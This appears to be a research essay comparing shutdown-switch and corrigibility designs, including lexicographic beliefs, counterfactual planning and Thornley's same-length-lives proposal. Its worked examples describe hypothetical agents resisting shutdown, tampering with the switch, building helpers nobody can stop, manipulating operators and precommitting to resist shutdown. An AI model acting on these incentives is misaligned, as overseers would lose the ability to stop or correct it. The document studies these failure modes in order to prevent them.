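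When the agent learns something, it drops every distribution that gave what it learned probability zero and updates the others. If each possible state has a positive probability in at least one distribution on the list, the agent has a belief after any event. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty* (1991), Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel set out the decision theory behind this. Standard expected utility theory doesn't define beliefs after an event of probability zero, and it can allow an action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Lexicographic beliefs can fix both problems.

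For a switch, the main theory could be that every press works, with a fallback theory that describes failures. If u is worth 10 under the fallback, the compensation is still 6, and a press is worth exactly 10 under the main theory, without any failures. Planning well for the failure branch makes no difference under the main theory but helps under the fallback, so an exact optimizer plans well for that branch.

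When p is zero, the earlier bound of η/p no longer limits an imperfect optimizer's loss in the failure branch, so a designer would have to make the agent replan if it ever reached that branch.

### The odds still have to come from somewhere

Lexicographic beliefs can replace the trembles in game theory. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) mix the levels of a list into one distribution. With two levels, the mixture gives weight 1 − r to the first and r to the second, and r shrinks to zero. They prove that for any finite set of actions, some sequence of mixtures ranks the actions exactly as the list does. Conversely, any sequence of distributions over finitely many states contains a subsequence of this form.

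This lets them describe equilibrium refinements without trembles. In a two-player game, a set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if and only if it is optimal under some lexicographic beliefs that have full support and in which each player's main theory matches what the other does. A proper equilibrium also requires each player to treat the other's better moves as infinitely more likely than worse ones. In the console game, the operator loses less by hitting pause than by hitting reset. The agent's main theory is that she touches neither button, its first fallback is that she hit pause, and its second is that she hit reset. Swapping the fallbacks still gives a perfect equilibrium, but not a proper one. With more than two players, everybody must also share the same beliefs about each player and treat the players' moves as independent in a strong sense.

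Blume and colleagues point out that players in a sequential equilibrium use their fallbacks only when something contradicts their main theory, whereas lexicographic players always use them to break ties.

The lost-signal example shows how much a list leaves unspecified. After a failed press, the agent should wait if the wire probably lost the operator's signal, and carry on if the switch probably rejected an intruder. In each version below, the main theory is that the wire never loses a signal and the switch never rejects an intruder.

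| First fallback | Second fallback | Belief in a lost signal after a failure | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% lost signal, 25% rejected press | None | 75% | Wait |
| 25% lost signal, 75% rejected press | None | 25% | Carry on |
| Lost signal | Rejected press | 100% | Wait |
| Rejected press | Lost signal | 0% | Carry on |

All four lists have full support, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. The first two correspond to ratios of k = 1/3 and k = 3, and the third to a lost signal with probability ε and a rejected press with probability ε². Writing a list is useful because it makes the designer state the odds openly, but the designer still has to decide what they are.

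An agent that can tamper with the switch can also override the fallback. It could loosen a connector so that the switch sometimes fails when the agent's lottery ticket wins. Failures would then be possible under the main theory, and all of them would occur with a winning ticket, so a failed press would be worth 1, compared with 0.92 when the switch already failed once in a million presses. The designer could prevent this by taking the value from the original fallback regardless of what the agent does.

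### Assuming a fixed chance of shutdown

A reader of *Corrigibility* proposed that the agent plan as though it would have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever people actually did. Its utility is

(1 − p) × u + p × (the most it could still get under v)

if nobody presses the button, and

p × v + (1 − p) × (the most it could still get under u)

if somebody does. The agent can't change the term in brackets once it has made its observation, so it maximizes v after a press and u otherwise. But its first action affects both terms, and it takes both objectives into account when choosing that action.

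This gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the earlier example, it could give up 0.1 of u to raise v from 4 to 9. It now does so if p is above 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. It also has a reason to make sure its helper programs can be stopped. If an unstoppable helper lowers v by 100, then at p = 2% the agent will give up up to about 2 units of u to build one that can be stopped.

The formula also avoids the simplest improbability drive. If something presses the button whenever a lottery ticket loses, the agent still values both objectives after every result, so the ticket is worth 0.1 as before.

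As p approaches zero, the agent stops preparing and plans only for u, as Armstrong's agent does. At exactly zero, v has no weight after a press, so the agent has no reason to shut down. Another reader's version avoids this by giving v its full weight after a press and adding the most the agent could get under u minus the most it could get under v. This version behaves as the first formula does when p approaches zero, but it doesn't require choosing a value for p.

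The first formula requires a designer to decide how much v matters compared with u. Doubling every value of v has the same effect as doubling the odds of shutdown, so no fact about the switch determines the right p. The proposal's author also worried about decisions with very high stakes. At p = 2%, the agent would favor a plan that gains 1,000 under u and loses 10,000 under v, because the expected gain of 980 exceeds the expected loss of 200. An agent convinced that saving the world required taking it over might therefore build helpers that nobody could stop. The author proposed making v penalize larger failures more heavily, but this requires a v that covers all of them.

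People's reactions cause trouble here too. Suppose u is worth 10 if nobody presses but at most 7 if somebody presses and the agent carries on, and v is worth the same in both cases. The agent will then give up as much as 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 to avoid an otherwise certain press.

A related version values the other objective by imagining that only the button's reading changes. Someone can exploit this by offering a deal in which the agent pays 1 unit of u and gets 2 back if the button reads "not pressed". Even if people are certain to press the button, the agent calculates u as if the button read "not pressed", expects a profit of 1 and accepts. It then loses 1. It would refuse if the payout depended on whether people had pressed the button, because the imagined change affects only the reading.

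### What people would have done anyway

Armstrong and O'Rourke replace a press with an event the agent can't influence, namely that people would have pressed if the agent had followed some default policy from the beginning. To find the probability of this event, the agent considers each way the world might have started. It multiplies the probability of that start, given everything it has seen, by the chance of a press under the default policy, then adds up the results. Neither number depends on what the agent does next, so the event is unriggable.

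In the concert example, the default is for the robot to ask every customer for identification. Under that policy, customers have wristbands if and only if they are old enough to drink. The robot therefore earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whatever wristbands it handed out, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Actually following the default would score badly, averaging −1 per customer, but the robot only has to imagine following it.

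The method doesn't work for a shutdown button because, as they acknowledge, it gives people control only in an imagined world. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and people would press the button of an idle agent 1% of the time. The real agent does something alarming, and people press the button. Shutting down is worth 4 under v and 3 under u, and carrying on is worth 1 under v and 10 under u. If the agent learns nothing new from the press about how the world started, it still gives v a weight of only 1%. Shutting down scores 3.01 and carrying on scores 9.91, so the agent ignores the button. Their causal counterfactual restores people's control, but it relies on rare events that really happen.

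### Planning in a world where the switch fails

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "effective disbelief" result is that an agent acts as if an unriggable event were impossible when its payoff for that event is constant. A designer could apply this to the event that the switch works, so that the agent plans as if every press will fail. But the switch must have a real chance of failing, because the equivalence involves dividing by the probability that it fails. With a perfect switch, that probability is zero after a press, and the agent gets the same constant whatever it does.

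The designer could try to make the agent actually believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives reasons to avoid this. A false belief may be hard to instill reliably, and the agent may later discover the truth. If it doesn't, it may distort its other beliefs to fit, for example by changing what it believes about physics to explain why nobody can switch it off.

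*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) keeps the agent's beliefs accurate. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designer specifies a second model that differs from it in chosen ways. The agent works out which action is best in the second model, then takes that action in the real world. Holtman proposes using this design for emergency stop buttons and for an input terminal that lets people improve the agent's reward function while reducing the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

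Suppose a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. A second model is the same except that the red die has a six on every side. If the green die lands the same way in both, the second model gives a higher score with probability 5/6, because the scores are equal only when the real red die shows a six. Nobody has to wait for a run of sixes or calculate a probability given one.

The designer of a switch could copy the agent's learned model and change the link between the button and the objective in the copy, so that a press leaves the objective at u. Calculating the expected value of u in this model doesn't require dividing by the probability of a failure. The agent gains nothing by loosening a connector, because every press in the model already fails, whether or not the agent's lottery ticket wins.

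The designer must still decide what else to change in the model. If people in the model react to a failed press as real people would, u may be worth 7 after a press and 10 without one, so the agent still has a reason to avoid presses. The designer could make the people in the model carry on calmly, which raises the 7 to 10. But the agent would then plan as though nobody will ever cut the power, and it would have no reason to save its work before a real power cut.

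An agent that plans in this model would also still make bad bets, such as buying the ticket that pays out only if a press fails, which never happens with a perfect switch. Thornley objects that Armstrong's agent and an earlier design of Holtman's act as if they were certain they won't be shut down. So they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command, and they make long-term investments even when shutdown is very likely. Both criticisms also apply to an agent that plans with a button that does nothing.

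### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences so that it never compares being shut down with carrying on. He treats each possible course of events as a life that ends when the agent is shut down. The agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. By his definition, the agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

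In practice, an agent chooses between actions that each make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley proves that, given further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, the agent will maximize the sum of its expected utilities for each length, ignoring how likely each length is. In his example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it, using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

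| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Ordinary expected number | Sum over the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer at either length.

The agent needs a value for each length under each action to fill in such a table, and that value is undefined if the length has probability zero. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never give any length probability zero. An agent that did, and updated in the usual way, could never raise that probability, whatever evidence it saw. So the switch can be perfect as long as the agent gives a small probability to its failing.

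Hudson objects that this treats survival after a shutdown command as guaranteed even when it is very unlikely, which can reduce performance and falls short of ensuring corrigibility. Another of Thornley's examples, with different probabilities, shows the problem. The agent can earn 1 now, or earn nothing now and 3 later if it is still running. Adding each option's payoff if the agent is shut down to its payoff if it keeps running gives 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. That is sensible if it has a 99% chance of still running. But if people have just ordered a shutdown and its chance of surviving is one in a million, the investment is worth 0.000003 on average, and the agent still prefers it to a certain 1.

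Thornley's proposal offers part of a reply. The designer can train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, so that it acts as if it had any fixed probability distribution over them. With weights of 1% on early shutdown and 99% on late, investing scores 2.97 and earning now scores 1. With the weights reversed, investing scores only 0.03. But the weights stay the same when a command arrives. An agent with a 1% weight on early shutdown will invest sensibly before the command but keep investing after it, when doing so no longer makes sense, so Hudson's objection still stands.

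Thornley accepts that such agents will be reckless. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance would steal an extra dollar even if this made early shutdown almost certain and probably cost the user a further $100. He answers that the agent still lets people shut it down, so they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can repair.

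These agents can also manage the news, which here means acting to make late shutdown better evidence of a good outcome. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss decides whether the agent can earn an extra 3 at a late stage, but people will probably shut it down early if the toss goes well. If the agent doesn't interfere, it survives to the late stage 10% of the time after a good toss and 50% of the time after a bad one, so its expected value given late shutdown is 2.5. If it builds a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after a good toss, the 10% rises to 40% and the expected value rises to about 3.33. Its expected value given early shutdown is 2 either way. If the agent gives early and late shutdown equal weight, it builds the robot unless doing so uses up more than about 0.42 of value.

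Thornley expects such commitments to take a lot of resources, and expects the ones that take the least to be obvious enough for people to notice. After the toss, the agent no longer gains by spending resources to resist. These are reasons to expect less manipulation, but they depend on what the agent can build with few resources.

The proposal includes a training method that reduces the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in an environment where the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices. Thornley and his coauthors found that this worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents.

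### Accidents, data, choices and manipulation

| Method | Real accidents | Data about the missing case | What the designer must choose | Main opening for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in failure | A fraction ε of presses | Failed presses | ε and the mix of failures | Influencing which presses fail |
| Lexicographic beliefs | None | None | The order and odds of impossible failures | Causing a real failure |
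| Fixed chance p | None | None | p, or the scale of v | Avoiding presses that people follow with obstruction |
| Default policy | None from the switch, but people lose control | Periods when the agent follows the default | The default | None through later actions |
| Effective disbelief | The same as a built-in failure | Failed presses | Which event to disbelieve | Bad bets |
| Counterfactual planning | None | Ordinary experience, except for the edited parts | Which parts to edit | Bad bets |
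| Thornley's agents | None | Training with lives of different lengths | A weight for each length | Cheap commitments made before news arrives |

Counterfactual planning looks like the closest substitute for a built-in failure, because it produces the same kind of answer and uses what the agent has learned about everything except the switch. Thornley's proposal is more attractive if the designer needs only a shutdown button and can tolerate some recklessness.

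Methods that don't use real failures can't detect errors in the values they use instead. Suppose a model predicts that u would be 12 after a failed press, when it would actually be 10. The compensation then makes a successful switch worth 12 to the agent, so an agent that expects 10 without a press will give up almost 2 to cause one. Because the switch never fails, nobody sees the failed press that would reveal the error.

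A designer could install switches that sometimes fail on a few machines that can do little harm, measure the value of u after a failed press, and use that figure for machines with perfect switches. The figure would apply to those machines only if people and agents behaved the same way in both settings.
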